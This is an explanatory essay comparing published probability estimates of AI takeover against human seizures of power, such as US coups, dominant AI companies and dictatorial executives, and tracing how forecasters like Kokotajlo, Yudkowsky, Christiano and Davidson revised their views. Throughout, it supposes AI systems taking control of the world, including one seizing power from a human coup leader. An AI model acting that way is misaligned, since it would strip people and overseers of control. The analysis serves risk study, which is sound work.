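| Metaculus, November 2025 | One AI company dominates the world economy | Five years after AGI | 6% | A company |
| will_aldred's question, November 2025 | An AI company is a military power | Five years after AGI | 6% | A company, alongside states |
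| Manifold, December 2025 | One superintelligence outgrows every single government before another exists | No deadline in the question | 64% | The AI, or whoever controls it |
| Ren and Khoja, December 2025 | Historians agree that the risk of catastrophe exceeded 33% | By 2060 | 80% | Not specified |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026, on The Diary Of A CEO | AI goes "horribly wrong" | No deadline | 70% | Not specified |
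| Metaculus, October 2026 | Humans are extinct | Five years after AGI | 1% | No humans |

### What happens when the estimates are put on the same scale?

Some of the figures assume that another event has already happened. The AI Futures Project's estimate for a dictatorial chief executive assumes that there is no AI takeover. If Kokotajlo's 70% consisted entirely of AI takeover, there would be a 30% chance of avoiding one, and the overall chance of such a dictator would be between

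0.3 × 2% = 0.6% and 0.3 × 20% = 6%

On those numbers, AI takeover is at least eleven times as likely as a dictatorial chief executive. But 70% is probably too high for AI takeover alone, and the team's members may not all share Kokotajlo's figure. With Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of AI takeover, the same guesses would give a 1.8% to 18% chance of a dictatorial chief executive. Combining the team's range with different people's estimates of AI takeover can therefore make human takeover look either negligible or more likely than AI takeover.

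The 2020 survey has the same problem, because it didn't require respondents to say how likely a catastrophe was. Its results therefore can't show how many of them thought a lone AI was a serious danger in absolute terms. If the chance of a catastrophe is Samotsvety's 31%, a 10% to 12.5% chance for a lone AI, given a catastrophe, becomes an overall chance of 3% to 4%.

Davidson gives 10% for both a coup in the United States and an AI takeover, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the coup would put one country under new rulers, while people who write about AI takeover usually mean the whole world. To compare them, we need the chance that someone who seized the United States would go on to dominate the rest of the world, and Davidson has given no number for this.

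Suppose the chance is 20%. This figure is invented, and no evidence supports it over 5% or 50%. The chance that an American coup leads to world domination is then

10% × 20% = 2%

If the chance that a successful American coup leads to world domination is 5% instead of 20%, the answer is 0.5%, and if it is 50%, the answer is 5%. Even at 100%, the answer would only equal Davidson's 10% for AI takeover. So someone who accepts both of his estimates should think that AI systems are more likely than an American coup leader to end up controlling the world, unless a coup is certain to lead to world domination.

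This calculation leaves out other ways for people to gain that much power. A Chinese leader might use AI to make his rule permanent and then dominate other countries, or an elected American government might dominate the world without a coup.

A probability for coups also does not cover Rose Hadshar's fear that power could become concentrated without one. She told Qureshi that checks and balances developed over centuries to work at human speed, so they are not guaranteed to restrain people with a vast and very fast AI workforce.

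The categories also overlap. If a general seized power in the United States with AI help in 2030 and the AI took power from him in 2031, both of Davidson's events would have happened. Adding the two estimates to get a 20% chance of "takeover" would count that scenario twice.

### Did the same people change their minds?

Kokotajlo comes closest to giving two dated estimates of the same event. In 2021 he reviewed *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 65%. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that he gave a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and he still gave that figure in July 2026. The events differ a little, but there is no sign that his overall concern has fallen or that he now thinks people are more likely than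 AI systems to take control.

He has changed his mind about how an actor might pull ahead. He withdrew his main soft-takeoff argument in January 2021 and later told 80,000 Hours that about ten AI minds could decide almost everything. His subject has also widened. In his team's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and spread AI's power widely, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, so its late date and happy ending aren't evidence that he has become more optimistic.

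Yudkowsky still writes about the same subject and holds the same view of who will end up in control. In 2008, Hanson read his view as "over 10%". That figure can't be compared with the near-certainty in the title of Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because the title's claim applies only if somebody builds superintelligence.

His words do suggest that he has become more pessimistic. In 2008 he hoped that careful researchers would build a friendly AI. In an April 2022 post announcing a "Death With Dignity" strategy, he wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem. A human ruler would need an AI that obeys, so his greater pessimism about alignment makes human takeover less likely on his view.

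Christiano doubted the forecast of a lone AI project from the start, so he can't have abandoned it later. In a 2019 interview he guessed that failing to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%. His 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of AI takeover is higher, but it measures something else. If a takeover would destroy only half of the future's value, for example, a 20% chance of one would reduce the expected value by 10%. His essays on losing control to many systems are also about AI takeover, so they show a change in how he thought it might happen and how many AI systems would be involved, but not a shift towards predicting human rulers.

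AI Impacts, which collects arguments about AI risk, lists Christiano, Yudkowsky and Bostrom among the people who probably endorse the argument that highly capable AI systems will end up controlling the future. It cites Bostrom's 2014 book, a 2021 statement by Christiano and a 2024 statement by Yudkowsky. The list doesn't show how confident any of them was, but it suggests that Christiano and Yudkowsky held this view after 2020.

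Bostrom is harder to classify. In 2002 he wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, but that figure covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. His argument in *Superintelligence* that a faster takeoff favours a single winner is conditional, so it doesn't provide a starting probability. He had also counted states and small groups among the possible winners since 2005. His 2024 book, *Deep Utopia*, is about how people might find meaning if technology solved most of their problems. This clear change of subject gives no reason to think he now considers AI systems less likely to dominate and human rulers more likely.

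Before the recent wave of papers, MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that AGI could let the people who controlled it lock in their values for a very long time. He discussed AI takeover as a separate danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists more dangers and discusses coups more, but it gives no probabilities that could show a change in forecast. It covers AI takeover only briefly, and others had already written about that topic, which suggests that he chose topics he thought people had neglected.

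Davidson changed his subject the most. In 2023 he was estimating how long takeoff would last, and by 2025 he was studying how a president or an executive could seize power. His two estimates of 10% both came after that change, so they can't show whether he used to think coups were less likely. They do show that he spent much of his time on human takeover without thinking it more likely than AI takeover.

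One of his revisions does favour a human-run organisation. He came to find it more plausible, though still unlikely, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. He gave no numbers, but a real shift in forecasts would consist of changes like this one, in which a person revises their view of how likely the same event is because of an argument.

Leopold Aschenbrenner may never have expected AI systems to win. He also reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2021, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 0.5%, less than a hundredth of Kokotajlo's figure. Three years later he became one of the most widely read forecasters of dominance by a state. His essays brought much more attention to state dominance, but his 2021 estimate was so low that he had almost no probability to move from AI systems to governments.
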